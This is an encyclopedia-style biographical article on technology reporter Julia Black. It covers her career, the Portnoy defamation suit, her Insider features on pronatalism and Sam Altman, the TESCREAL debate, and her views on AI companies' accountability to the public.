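# Julia Black, technology reporter: career and coverage of AI and effective altruism

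## Where Julia Black has worked

Julia Black is an American journalist who writes long features about the people who run the technology industry and their ideas. She has worked for Insider and The Information, and in December 2025 Vanity Fair hired her to start in January 2026. Readers interested in AI are most likely to know her from two Insider articles: a late 2022 feature on Elon Musk and others in technology who want people to have more children, and a 2023 profile of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In *Pronatalism and Silicon Valley's Right-Wing Turn*, a May 2023 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Black said she had always been interested in what very rich and powerful people discuss in private and how those conversations affect everyone else.

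Much of that work covers a few movements that overlap in Silicon Valley. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The rationalists are a community centred on online forums and the San Francisco Bay Area. They study how to reason well and were early to focus on the risks of AI.

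Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, and some people in the technology industry support it as a remedy for falling birth rates. Khan, who interviewed the head of the campaign group Pronatalist.org on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, cited as context a 2020 study in *The Lancet* which projected that world population could peak at about 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to about 8.8 billion by 2100. In the 2023 interview, Black described all these ideas as interconnected, though a person can hold any one of them without the others.

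### Early posts and freelance work

Black started in book publishing at HarperCollins, then moved to Esquire, where she wrote about pop culture and edited features. She also worked at the food magazine Bon Appétit. *Insider hires Black as a correspondent* (Roush, 2021) lists these jobs in a notice on Talking Biz News, a site that follows job moves in business journalism. Her staff biography at The Information also lists Vox Media. Neither source gives her education or the dates of these early jobs, and nor do the other notices and biographies published by her employers and the trade press.

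As a freelancer, Black wrote for Billboard, The Daily Beast and a daily media newsletter called Off the Record. Later biographies also list The Verge and The Fine Print. The Fine Print covers the media business, and her author page there, *Julia Black*, lists 14 articles. Their subjects include union organising at The New York Times, the underpaid editors behind Substack newsletters, and product recommendations that had come to resemble marketing for Amazon. One article follows a defamation suit that Gawker's editorial director brought against The Daily Beast. In 2022, Black became a defendant in a defamation suit over the investigation that came just before her first staff job at Insider.

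### The Portnoy investigation

The story was about Dave Portnoy, the founder of Barstool Sports, a sports and pop-culture blog. Much of what is public about Black's reporting comes from the ruling that ended Portnoy's lawsuit, *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2022), by F. Dennis Saylor, then chief judge of the federal district court in Massachusetts. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to take the plaintiff's well-pleaded facts as true, so parts of the account are Portnoy's version.

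Insider assigned Black a general profile of Portnoy in March 2021. In April she emailed him to ask for an interview, writing that there was "no particular angle" and that she wanted to cover everything from the media company to his part in the craze for "meme stocks", shares that small investors bid up together online. Portnoy declined. In mid-April, according to an Insider statement that Mamamia quoted, a woman told Black about a frightening sexual encounter with Portnoy, and the profile turned into an investigation. Portnoy later argued that Black "had an agenda from day one". The ruling gives only the month of the email, so it is not clear whether Black wrote it before or after her conversation with the woman.

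Black spent months on her Insider story about Dave Portnoy. Axios' *Dave Portnoy drops appeal over his lawsuit against Insider* (2023) quotes the article's description of its sources as more than two dozen people with direct experience of Portnoy and Barstool, including eight current or former employees. On 1 November 2021, Black sent Portnoy a list of 38 allegations and, by Portnoy's account, demanded answers within 24 hours. Insider published the story on 4 November.

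The article centred on two young women, given the pseudonyms Allison and Madison, who alleged that sexual encounters with Portnoy, then 44, had turned violent and humiliating. Madison alleged that he began filming her without asking. Black also reported that Allison, who was 19 at the time of her encounter, did not describe it as sexual assault.

Portnoy denied everything. In a ten-minute video quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, he predicted that Insider would never prove anything because nothing had happened. Mediaite's *Dave Portnoy's Defamation Lawsuit vs. Insider Dismissed* reports that he also called the article "100 percent false".

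According to Portnoy's complaint, Black asked her Twitter followers for more tips minutes after publication. On 2 February 2022, Insider published a second article, by Black and her colleague Melkorka Licea, in which three more women alleged that Portnoy had filmed them during sex without asking. The reporters had sent Portnoy 28 points for comment two weeks earlier, and his lawyer had replied the next day that the allegations were provably false and that Insider should not publish them. In an accompanying note, Insider's editor-in-chief, Nicholas Carlson, argued that it is newsworthy when a rich, famous and powerful person uses that power to harm others.

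Portnoy boasted that he had seen the second article before it was published, and posted passages that were not in the published version. The Daily Beast's *Barstool Boss Dave Portnoy May Have a Mole at Insider* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that staff feared a leak and that Insider had looked into it.

On 7 February 2022, Portnoy sued Insider, its chief executive Henry Blodget, Carlson, Black and Licea for defamation and invasion of privacy. In the complaint, he alleged a smear campaign meant to sell subscriptions and said Insider employees had urged Barstool's advertisers to leave. He also noted that both articles appeared around the quarterly results of Penn National Gaming, which owned 36% of Barstool. He estimated the lost advertising at $12 million or more.

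Saylor dismissed the case on 7 November 2022. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Nobody disputed that Portnoy was a public figure, so Saylor had to decide whether the complaint contained facts from which a court could reasonably infer actual malice.

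Saylor found that it did not. Neither hostility towards Portnoy nor a wish to make money from paywalled articles would be enough. Portnoy did not dispute having sex with the women or filming them, which made it hard to argue that their accounts were too improbable for Insider to believe. The complaint did not allege that the sources were fake or misquoted. Insider had asked for comment and published the denials. Its reporters had checked the women's accounts against photographs, messages, videos, medical reports, police documents and an Uber receipt, and had spoken to at least three friends who saw or heard from the women soon afterwards. The articles also included facts that helped Portnoy, such as that some of the women stayed in touch with him after the encounters they complained of.

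The privacy claim also failed. Portnoy had objected to the publication of private messages and argued that the allegations fell outside the #MeToo movement because none of the women worked for Barstool. Saylor thought that argument too narrow and held that consent and imbalances of power in sexual relationships are matters of public concern outside the workplace too.

Saylor did not decide whether the allegations were true. Mediaite reported that Saylor had agreed with Insider that Portnoy could not prove the statements false, but the court found it unnecessary to reach that argument. The ruling contains an unusually detailed public account of how Black works, which is favourable to her on the points that bear on recklessness.

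After a federal judge dismissed Barstool Sports founder Dave Portnoy's defamation lawsuit, an Insider spokesperson told Law&Crime that the reporting had been "careful, fair, and accurate". Portnoy's lawyers appealed within days, but on 2 February 2023 Axios reported that both sides had agreed to dismiss the appeal and pay their own costs. According to one source, Portnoy's side had made the approach.

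### Insider and The Information

By then Black had been on Insider's staff for more than a year. On 10 November 2021, six days after the first Portnoy article, Roush reported that Insider had hired her as a correspondent. Carlson announced the hire on Twitter, calling her "persistent, fair, a talented writer, and a delight to work with". She had become a senior correspondent by the time she gave the podcast interview in May 2023.

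Black worked at Business Insider, a New York news company that Blodget co-founded, when it was called Insider. The German publisher Axel Springer owned it. According to Portnoy's complaint, its sites had 114 million unique American visitors a month in 2020 and somewhat more than 100,000 paying subscribers. The first Portnoy article was for subscribers, and Insider ran a "68% off" promotion on the day it appeared.

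In July 2023 Black moved to The Information, a subscription news site about the technology industry. Roush, in *The Information hires Black to write features*, described the job as writing features about companies and people in technology. She wrote for The Weekend, the site's features section, where her beat included technology, media, politics and culture.

The Information promotes its exclusive reporting and its reference material for people in the technology industry, such as organisation charts of large companies and databases of AI start-ups and data centres. One promotion offered a two-year subscription at $299 a year, advertised as 25% off. A feature there reaches fewer of the general public than it would on an open site, but its readers are more likely to work in the industry it describes.

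In December 2024, The Information gave Black a new beat for the coming year, technology policy and the Trump administration, as Roush reported in *Black to cover tech policy and Trump administration for The Information*. She had left the company by 15 April 2025, according to Roush (2025) in *Black departs The Information*, which gives no reason for her departure and mentions no next employer.

### Omidyar Network and Vanity Fair

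On 9 July 2025 the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2025) named Black one of six new Reporters in Residence, in a programme that has supported freelance journalists since early 2023. The six were to spend half a year reporting on the rules, institutions, people and narratives that shape technology. Black's residency was a temporary grant, not a staff job, although her biography appears on the organisation's website.

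For that round, which ran from July to December 2025, Omidyar Network advertised $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, a total of $50,000. The reporters were contractors without benefits, but they had access to the organisation's staff and partners. On its *Reporters in Residence Program* page, which now lists Black as a former resident, Omidyar Network promises reporters full editorial control.

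The money does come from an organisation with views on Black's subject. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pamela built it as a hybrid of a charity and a company. It has committed more than $1.94 billion to projects that fit its aims, which it now describes as steering the digital revolution towards shared power and prosperity. *Omidyar's Latest Effort to "Reimagine Capitalism"*, an article on the programme's launch, notes that the network had for some years criticised both the technology sector and capitalism and sought ways to repair them. Black's critical reporting on Silicon Valley fits that agenda well, but she had been doing it since 2022, and the Insider articles that made her name among AI readers came out at least two years before the residency, so the grant cannot account for them.

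Omidyar Network's biography, *Julia Black*, describes her as a Brooklyn-based features writer who covers the technology industry's role in shaping politics and society. It mentions Musk, Altman and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, and its list of her topics includes Christianity in technology circles, the industry's move to the political right and the growing use of advanced reproductive technologies.

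As the residency was ending, Black found her next staff job. *Vanity Fair hires Black as tech and business correspondent* (Roush, 2025) reported on 12 December that she would start at the magazine in January 2026.

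## From a tip about Elon Musk to effective altruism

Black came to the subject of effective altruism through a story about Elon Musk. In May 2023, she described this on Tech Won't Save Us, where she and the host, Paris Marx, discussed why technology billionaires had taken up pronatalism and how that fitted with the industry's move to the right.

A little over a year before the interview, a source in Austin told Black that Musk had more children than the public knew about, and that his large family was part of a worldview. She thought this sounded crazy and almost dropped the lead. But Musk was posting on Twitter about fertility rates, population and civilisation, in phrases she later recognised as a movement's buzzwords, so she did some reporting.

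The first result was a news story that Insider published on the evening of 6 July 2022, reporting that Musk had twins with Shivon Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company, Neuralink (Gilman, 2022, *Elon Musk reportedly fathered twins last year with a Neuralink executive*). Insider had obtained court documents. According to BuzzFeed News, Zilis was Neuralink's director of operations and special projects, had begun advising OpenAI in 2015, and became a project director at Tesla in 2017. She was also on OpenAI's board, as Black pointed out to Marx.

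The documents confirmed the part of the tip about the number of children. Within hours, Musk supplied some evidence for the part about a worldview, tweeting that he was doing his best to help the "underpopulation crisis" and that a collapsing birth rate was by far the biggest danger to civilisation (Fortune, 2022). The tweet is good evidence of what Musk believed, but weaker evidence that he had planned his family around that belief.

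As Black continued reporting, people who had known Musk for years told her that the interest was long-standing, and his father, Errol Musk, told her on the record that his son should spread his "superior DNA" as a monarch would. As she talked to more people in the movement, she came to see it as methodical.

### The pronatalism feature

Insider published Black's feature on the movement in November 2022. Its main subjects are Malcolm and Simone Collins, then 36 and 35, a couple with careers in venture capital who founded the campaign group Pronatalist.org. Black also interviewed Errol Musk and an anonymous source who had worked closely with Elon Musk for several years. Linda Avey, a co-founder of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, acknowledged the movement's influence on the Texas technology scene.

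Much of the article is about which people pronatalists want more of. Errol Musk worried about birth rates in "productive nations", and the Collinses spoke of "cosmopolitan society". According to the anonymous source, Elon Musk believed that wealth was directly linked to IQ, and he pressed the rich men he knew to have as many children as they could. In February 2022 Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and an ally of Musk, hosted a gathering near Austin to discuss "The End of Western Civilization". Black also noted that white supremacists have used the fear of falling birth rates to justify violence.

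The Collinses told Black that people who decide not to have children very often support gay rights, women's education and climate activism. The couple believe that genes carry these traits, so they worry that the values could die out with the people who hold them. The argument holds only if political values are strongly heritable and upbringing and persuasion do little to make up for the loss.

The couple also consider genes when choosing embryos. Simone Collins found it funny that people were so afraid of accusations of Nazism. She said she was eliminating embryos only from her own genetic pool. Students for Life (2023), an American anti-abortion group, later quoted her remarks.

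Embryo selection requires IVF. A laboratory tests the DNA of several embryos and, for a trait such as intelligence, adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a score. The parents can then choose the one with the best score, but only from the embryos they have, and the score reflects only part of what makes people differ. Black told Marx that the geneticists she spoke to for the story disagreed about whether the technologies pronatalists were counting on actually work. She said that two parents with very high IQs are not guaranteed a child with a very high IQ, and that nobody knows how children will respond to being treated as a project.

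### Eight children for 11 generations

The Collinses also told Black that if each of their descendants had at least eight children for 11 generations, the family would outnumber the current human population. Malcolm said they could then "set the future of our species".

The arithmetic is correct. Eight children become 64 grandchildren and 512 great-grandchildren, and the 11th generation has about 8.6 billion members (8^11). The world's population had just reached 8 billion when the feature came out.

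The assumptions are much harder to meet. For about 300 years, every descendant has to survive, be able to have eight children and want to. Small shortfalls compound, so with six children each, the 11th generation would have about 363 million members. The calculation also compares a future family with today's population, although the population may be very different by then.

Every descendant also has to have children with someone outside the family. The tenth generation would have 1.07 billion members, who would need as many unrelated partners. If the Collinses' grandchildren and later descendants had children within the family instead, each couple's eight children would have two Collins parents, so the population would grow fourfold per generation rather than eightfold. The 11th generation would number about 17 million.

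Finding partners outside the family keeps the total high, but each generation inherits less of the couple's DNA. A member of the 11th generation would get, on average, 1/1,024 of their DNA from Malcolm and Simone. That is a serious problem for a plan to pass on particular genes, but less of a problem for a plan to pass on a family culture.

Readers on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, disagreed about how seriously to take the calculation. One argued that only subcultures like Quiverfull, a Christian movement that rejects birth control, average eight children, and that a great many of the people raised in them leave. Another thought the part about 11 generations was obviously a joke.

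### What the feature says about effective altruism

Black mentions EA and longtermism only a few times in her long article. She reports that the Collinses regard pronatalism as a natural extension of the philosophies popular in technology hubs such as Austin. Their conversations with her often returned to longtermism, EA and transhumanism (the idea of using technology to enhance human beings), she writes. She describes EA as a philanthropic system currently focused on stopping AI from wiping out humanity, which leaves out the movement's work on global health and animal welfare.

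Black connects Musk to longtermism in several ways. She writes that he was echoing Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, who had worried that declining fertility among "intellectually talented individuals" could bring down advanced society. She describes Musk as a major donor to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. She also cites text messages, released in Musk's legal fight with Twitter, in which the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill offered to introduce him to Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried had given millions of dollars to longtermist organisations before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The offer shows that Musk and MacAskill were in contact, but is not evidence that Bankman-Fried or the people around him cared about birth rates.

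The Collinses never directly associated with Bankman-Fried, according to the article, but they saw an opportunity in his downfall. On 12 November, the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Simone texted Black that "our faction", which she described as more conservative and pronatalist, was now "100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction" in EA.

Black's treatment of MacAskill is less satisfactory. She says that he had never explicitly endorsed pronatalism and that he declined an interview. But she writes that his book *What We Owe the Future* offered cloning or genetic optimisation as one solution to technological stagnation. In the book, MacAskill does say that cloning scientists with "Einstein-level research abilities", or engineering people to have greater ones, could make up for a smaller population. He then says that society has decided against human cloning, that this "may well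 be for the best", and that cloning could increase the risk of locking in bad values. Black's summary makes him seem keener on the idea than he was. When an EA Forum user posted the full passage, the person who had asked about it found it less awful than the partial quotation, but still bad.

Black's shorter companion article, *'Pronatalism' explained*, makes a stronger claim than the feature's report of what the Collinses believe. Black writes in her own voice that some pronatalist thinking "traces back to" longtermism, and supports this with Bostrom's worry and a remark by Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's best-known critics. Torres argued that longtermism implies people in rich countries matter more. Neither quotation establishes where pronatalists got their ideas. Musk's 2015 biography included his concern about population before the word longtermism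 was in general use.

The same article also offers an explanation that does not depend on longtermism. In the 2010s, technology billionaires such as Peter Thiel and Larry Ellison invested in companies that hoped to defy death. Black suggests that as these billionaires aged and radical life extension looked less likely in their lifetimes, some people in their world turned to having many children and funding fertility technology. Simone Collins told her that people in this subculture see children as their "pathway to immortality".

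### TESCREAL

By the time of the podcast, Black was using the term TESCREAL for what she thought connected these ideas. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru proposed the term in 2023, after Black's feature, so she was applying it to reporting she had already done.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defines the less familiar parts of the acronym. Extropians want to settle space and create or become new kinds of minds, and cosmism is nearly a synonym for extropianism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future.

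*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, sets out her and Torres's argument that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) stems from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps their builders avoid accountability. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres's introduction to the term TESCREAL, applies the argument to both AI's boosters and those who fear it will destroy humanity, tracing the two camps to a common origin.

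Black's version is more psychological. She told Marx that rationalism was the one ideology that included all the others, because it meant optimising everything and removing emotion and fairness from decisions. She argued that someone who thinks that way will more easily accept inequality between supposedly superior and inferior people. Her "best theory" was that pronatalists were trying to make the public comfortable with the language of eugenics before gene editing became legal, whether or not the technology worked yet.

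Pronatalism is not one of the seven ideologies in the acronym, so the case for connecting it to EA depends on the people involved and what they believe. Black gave good evidence of Musk's interest in birth rates and his contact with longtermists. Musk had also tweeted in August 2022 that MacAskill's book was a close match for his philosophy. The article's evidence that the Collinses were in or near EA is Simone's text message. There is further evidence outside the article. The couple had promoted their cause in a post on the EA Forum, and Pronatalist.org received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

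Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas share roots in eugenics, but Black did not establish this independently. She claimed on the podcast that people were running a "very strategic program" to spread the ideas, which goes further than anything she documented. Several rich people who know each other and have similar worries could produce much the same pattern without such a programme.

### The replies from effective altruists and other critics

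In the essay, which appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to EA, Brennan accepts part of the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is delayed. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to other stars. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice these shared assumptions, much as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections.

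Brennan objects when Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. The same objection applies to some of what Black told Marx. She described longtermism as a duty to future simulated people living on microchips in space. Some longtermists take that idea seriously, but people can care about the distant future without believing it.

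Torres's other main charge is that longtermists would sacrifice people alive now for a distant paradise. Brennan replies that large EA funders support work on both present needs and the long-term future, and that what is good for people in the short run, such as peace and health, is usually good in the long run too. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement over priorities is factual, since people who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. These are good replies to the charge of extremism, but they don't settle the historical question of how much these movements owe to eugenics.

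Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the acronym TESCREAL implied he was in league with them. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called the term highly polemical, Torres answered that this was "in the eye of the beholder".

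Someone started a discussion of Black's feature on the EA Forum. The poster wrote that the article "isn't great" but wanted to warn others about Simone's text message, which suggested a possible "opportunistic power grab", and asked whether EA's leaders could distance themselves from the couple. The post received many downvotes.

Some replies were about the reporting. One commenter complained that the article moved between people without making clear how they were related or how much they had influenced each other, and noted that Black had paraphrased several of the most damaging claims about the Collinses. The same commenter was troubled by the text message because it was in Simone's own words, but thought EA was very unlikely to fall for such poor reasoning. Another commenter saw the message as a slightly cynical prediction, not proof of a plot, and observed months later that it had not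 come true.

Others defended a milder pronatalism, or at least the freedom to discuss it. One did not want the forum to make it politically unacceptable to find pronatalist arguments compelling. The poster replied that nobody would expect a long debate before someone warned about a faction of flat-earthers. A later commenter, who listened regularly to the Collinses' podcast, had begun to turn against pronatalism because more people would eat more meat and so cause more animal suffering, an objection that Black's article does not raise. The thread is a small sample of effective altruists, but it includes both supporters of higher birth rates and people who wanted nothing to do with the Collinses.

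### How later writers used the feature

By April 2023, another feature had credited Black's article with helping to bring the movement to wider attention. Writers with very different politics drew on it. Students for Life repeated the calculation about 11 generations and attacked the couple's treatment of embryos, disputing Simone's description of the embryos as "only Malcolm and me". Karpf, in *Pronatalism*, pointed readers to Black's article while arguing that Musk's alarm was overblown, since an ageing population can be a lasting drag on an economy without being an apocalypse.

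Other journalists who retold the story tied the Collinses' pronatalism more closely to EA than Black had. *Pro-natalism* (2024), a post on Freethought Blogs, quotes a Guardian profile that described it as "born from" effective altruism. Black had reported only that the couple saw it as a natural extension of several philosophies, including EA.

The Collinses benefited from the attention. In 2024 The Conversation called them leading spokespeople for pronatalism, and Simone ran for the Pennsylvania House of Representatives as a Republican, losing by 17.5 points. Hope not Hate, a British anti-racism group that investigated the couple, lists Business Insider among the outlets that covered them and credits them with a "sharp understanding of the media ecosystem" and a habit of speaking in quotable soundbites. One such soundbite, the line about eight children for 11 generations, appears near the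 top of Black's article.

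## The Sam Altman profile and Black's views on AI

Between covering pronatalism and OpenAI, Black wrote about Lex Fridman, an AI researcher whose podcast is popular with technology leaders. He started it in 2018 as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and it had 3.6 million subscribers by 2024, according to his Wikipedia article, *Lex Fridman*. Insider published Black's article, *Peace, love, and Hitler*, on 3 April 2023. She later told Paris Marx that its thesis was roughly that Fridman widens the "Overton window", the range of ideas people find acceptable to discuss, by presenting contentious ideas as mere questions. She was also struck by his hopes for close relationships between people and machines, including a refrigerator that remembers its owner's late-night ice cream binges. Timnit Gebru praised the article on Twitter, calling Black "one of the few on to these people".

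### Insider's profile of Altman

Later that month, Insider published Black's profile of Sam Altman. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and its board dismissed and then reinstated Altman that November. Black interviewed him and, by her own account, argued with him. The profile opens with a gathering at Altman's house for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project he co-founded, and also covers OpenAI and the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy.

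Altman's three businesses are all connected to AI. Worldcoin scans people's eyes so that they can prove online that they are human, which matters more as AI gets better at imitating people. Helion hopes to supply cheap electricity, which AI data centres use in large amounts. In May 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, announced an agreement to buy power from Helion, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is plowing ahead with nuclear fusion*.

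Marx brought up a detail from the profile: Altman had not been to a grocery store in four or five years. Marx took this as a sign that people like Altman lack a basic understanding of how most people live. It is a memorable detail but slight evidence, since that period included the pandemic, when many people had their food delivered. (Altman was also an investor in Instacart, which delivers groceries.)

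The profile also covers the idea that humans and machines will merge. Marx connected this with a tweet in which Altman suggested that people are "stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for language models that string words together by probability without understanding them. Marx suggested that the stakes may seem lower to someone who thinks humans are machines and the world may be a computer simulation. Black agreed enthusiastically and brought up longtermists' concern for simulated people. But longtermists who share that concern think a simulated life matters as much as any other, so for them the stakes are higher.

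OpenAI had ties to effective altruism. Many of the employees most concerned with safety were early adherents, and Sam Bankman-Fried was among the investors who put $250 million into the company behind Worldcoin. Neither fact makes Altman an effective altruist, and Black did not call him one on the podcast. She was mainly interested there in whether he could explain what he was building to the people who would have to live with it.

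### A mother of three in ten years' time

Black asked Altman to imagine an average American, such as a mother of three in her forties earning $50,000 a year, and to tell that woman what her life might look like in ten years and how his products might affect it. Black wanted to know whether the woman would still have a job and her children would still be going to school. She told Marx that she had explained the question several ways, but that it "just blew his mind" and he had no answer.

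Altman had published part of an answer two years earlier in a 2021 blog post, "Moore's Law for Everything", where he wrote that within ten years AI could generate enough wealth to pay every adult in the United States $13,500 a year. If the woman in Black's question kept her job, the payment would raise her income by 27%, to $63,500. If she lost her job to AI and found no other, she would have to support three children on 27% of her old salary. The figure is therefore useful mainly if one also knows what would happen to her job, which is what Black was asking.

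In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a share of computing power instead of a universal basic income, and in April 2026 he told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed in a basic income as much as he once had.

Altman's other public answers have been vaguer. At an event in the spring of 2023, he told an audience to accept that the future would be "very different and probably wonderfully better", which he said drew a lot of nervous laughter (Weil, 2023, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*). Two years later, he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next", and Lichtenberg (2025) used the remark in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

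The question may have been unfair. Altman could reasonably say that nobody can forecast one family's life ten years ahead, and that a confident answer would have been worse than none. Similarly, people who expected electricity to make countries richer could not have said how it would affect a particular candlemaker.

But Black objected to the contrast with OpenAI's marketing, saying that AI companies promise "radical abundance" and then cannot describe what it would mean for anyone. If the future is too uncertain for them to describe, they have no basis for promising abundance. A country can also become much richer while a particular woman loses her job, so a forecast of total wealth does not establish whether she will be better off.

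### What AI companies owe the public

Black thinks people with this much influence should communicate almost as politicians do, explaining what they are making and taking feedback. She also thinks the public should openly discuss how the products will shape their lives. She made this argument to Altman and in the profile.

Black said that Altman, to her surprise, "sort of agreed" that technology companies should not be left to rule society, and that he was begging for more regulation of AI. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed that a new agency license the most capable models. In September 2026 he backed a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the development of advanced AI, and argued for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

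Altman has been less accommodating about whether people should have a choice. Black told Marx that the public was being "opted in whether or not we want to be". At a G20 meeting in September 2026, Altman urged countries to adopt AI and called its use "non-negotiable", comparing it to electricity. He seems both to favour strict rules for AI companies and to think that everyone will have to use their products.

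Black argued for openness mainly by comparing AI with social media. When she first used Instagram, she could not see how it would make money from people posting pictures. She later found that it had changed her tastes, purchases and political views, and she called herself an addict. She wondered how society would be different if people had known the risks before they signed up. With AI, she saw the same "refusal to spell things out" about what would happen to people's jobs, brains and daily lives.

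Marx thought there was more reason for hope this time, because journalists and the public were questioning the companies' promises much earlier and most people accepted that some regulation was necessary. Black hoped he was right, but said she came away "petrified" whenever she talked to people in AI who knew what they were talking about.

The comparison has a weakness that neither of them raised. Black said on the podcast, without giving evidence, that the leaders of social media companies had known early on that their business was about gathering data and changing behaviour. If so, they could have told people. Altman, by her account, was *unable* to say what AI would do to an ordinary person's life. Companies can be made to disclose a risk they have found, but they can't disclose what they don't know. If Altman did not know, the better remedies are research into AI's effects, or a slower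 rollout that gives people time to observe them.

Black gave examples of what AI was already doing. A psychologist had told her about teenagers who no longer wanted to see their friends because they had a chatbot, and about a man who asked a chatbot for marriage advice and benefited from it. She also described men who were heartbroken when a company changed the software behind their AI girlfriends. Marx objected that a chatbot is not intelligent and cannot be a friend. Black replied that many people would disagree, and some would ask what the difference is if the AI is convincing enough. She thought this view was "nuts" but worth understanding because people who hold it have a lot of power.

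Black also saw benefits in AI. On the morning of the interview, she had coffee with the founder of an AI company, who told her that AI would lead to "augmented humans". He gave the early example of Google Translate, which lets people communicate in languages they never learned. Black, who has a terrible sense of direction, said that Google Maps does something similar for her. By the end of the conversation, the founder conceded that bad actors might misuse his company's open-source technology and that misinformation was going to be "really bad".

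### Doubts about Washington

Black wanted technology companies and the government to work together more closely, and thought both would benefit. But she did not want to live in a "technocracy", and she disliked the idea of solving problems such as homelessness with data. She had friends who worked in social services, and she thought the problems they dealt with were too complex and human to solve that way.

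She had little confidence in the government either. Earlier that month, the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to meet Vice President Kamala Harris. Black thought the meeting was for show, and said President Joe Biden had stopped in for three minutes to take a photo. She also doubted that a president of about 80 was the right person to understand AI, and expected the next election to produce another president around that age.

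One meeting is weak evidence about a whole government, and Black did not discuss any particular bill or agency. Her position also leaves it unclear who should govern the companies if they should not govern themselves and Washington is not competent to do it. Her answer on the podcast was that journalists can at least make people aware of what is going on.

Governments have done more since then. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to top models. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the scheme as a licensing system in practice.

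These measures address a narrower problem than the one Black raised. A safety framework sets out how a company will look for severe dangers in its models and respond to them. OpenAI could publish an excellent one without addressing what will happen to the mother of three's job.

### No stated view on technical AI safety

Black's public views on AI are about power and accountability: who makes the decisions, what they believe and whether they have to explain themselves. She has made no known public statements on technical AI safety, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend and testing whether they do. She has not said publicly how likely she thinks AI is to escape human control, or which safety methods she finds promising.

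Black came closest to addressing the risk that AI could kill everyone in an aside to Marx. After describing the companies' promises of a fantastic future, she added, "Unless it kills us all, by the way, which I always add". This shows she knew about the concern, but not how seriously she took it. Her fear after talking to people in AI is not much more informative, because the dangers she went on to name were misinformation and misuse.

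After joining The Information, Black returned to the podcast Tech Won't Save Us for a bonus episode called "Sam Altman's Self-Serving AGI Future". The show released it to paying supporters, with a free Patreon preview. The title is much harsher than anything Black said about Altman in 2023, but the show chose it, and it may not be how she would put it.

### A "traditional reporter" with strong opinions

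In the 2023 interview, Black called herself "a pretty traditional reporter". She said she talks to a lot of different people, puts the facts on paper, lets readers decide, and tries not to add too much judgement of her own.

She also said in that interview that some of the ideas she covered were "fascist-leaning" and that pronatalism was almost a propaganda movement. She feared a "Soylent world", named after the meal-replacement drink, in which efficiency matters more than burgers, friends and love. She hoped that exposing what powerful people want would help everyone else "push back on them a little bit".

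A reporter who hopes that readers will push back cares what they decide, and can influence them without printing anything false by choosing which facts and quotations to include. Readers cannot easily detect this because they do not see what was left out. Someone Black asks for an interview might also hear the podcast and conclude that she has already made up her mind.

Black answered that it is "ridiculous" to pretend that reporters have no values, and that some of these will come through in their work. She thought this was fair, since if Elon Musk can build his values into his projects, other people can ask about their own. Marx agreed and said that a writer's values also affect which stories they want to tell.

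That is a good defence of having opinions and choosing subjects because of them, but it does not show that the opinions leave the reporting unaffected. The evidence on that is mixed. The Portnoy ruling favoured her, but her pronatalism feature was not entirely fair to William MacAskill on cloning. She can be generous to people she criticises. She told Marx that Musk was "really, really smart" about engineering, and she volunteered that Altman had surprised her by agreeing with her.

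Fridman could offer a similar defence, that he lets people explain themselves and leaves the audience to judge, but Black thought that in his case this made bad ideas more acceptable. Her method differs from his because a reporter who prints a claim is expected to find out whether it is true and to ask the people who dispute it, as Black did when she asked geneticists about embryo selection.

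## Reporting for The Information and Vanity Fair

The two earliest articles in Black's author archive at The Information are about AI. One is an interview with Cristóbal Valenzuela, the chief executive of Runway, which makes video-generating software. The interview's headline quotes "Not Everyone Is Trying to Build God" and mentions "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI could end in catastrophe. The other article is about celebrities who license AI doubles of themselves.

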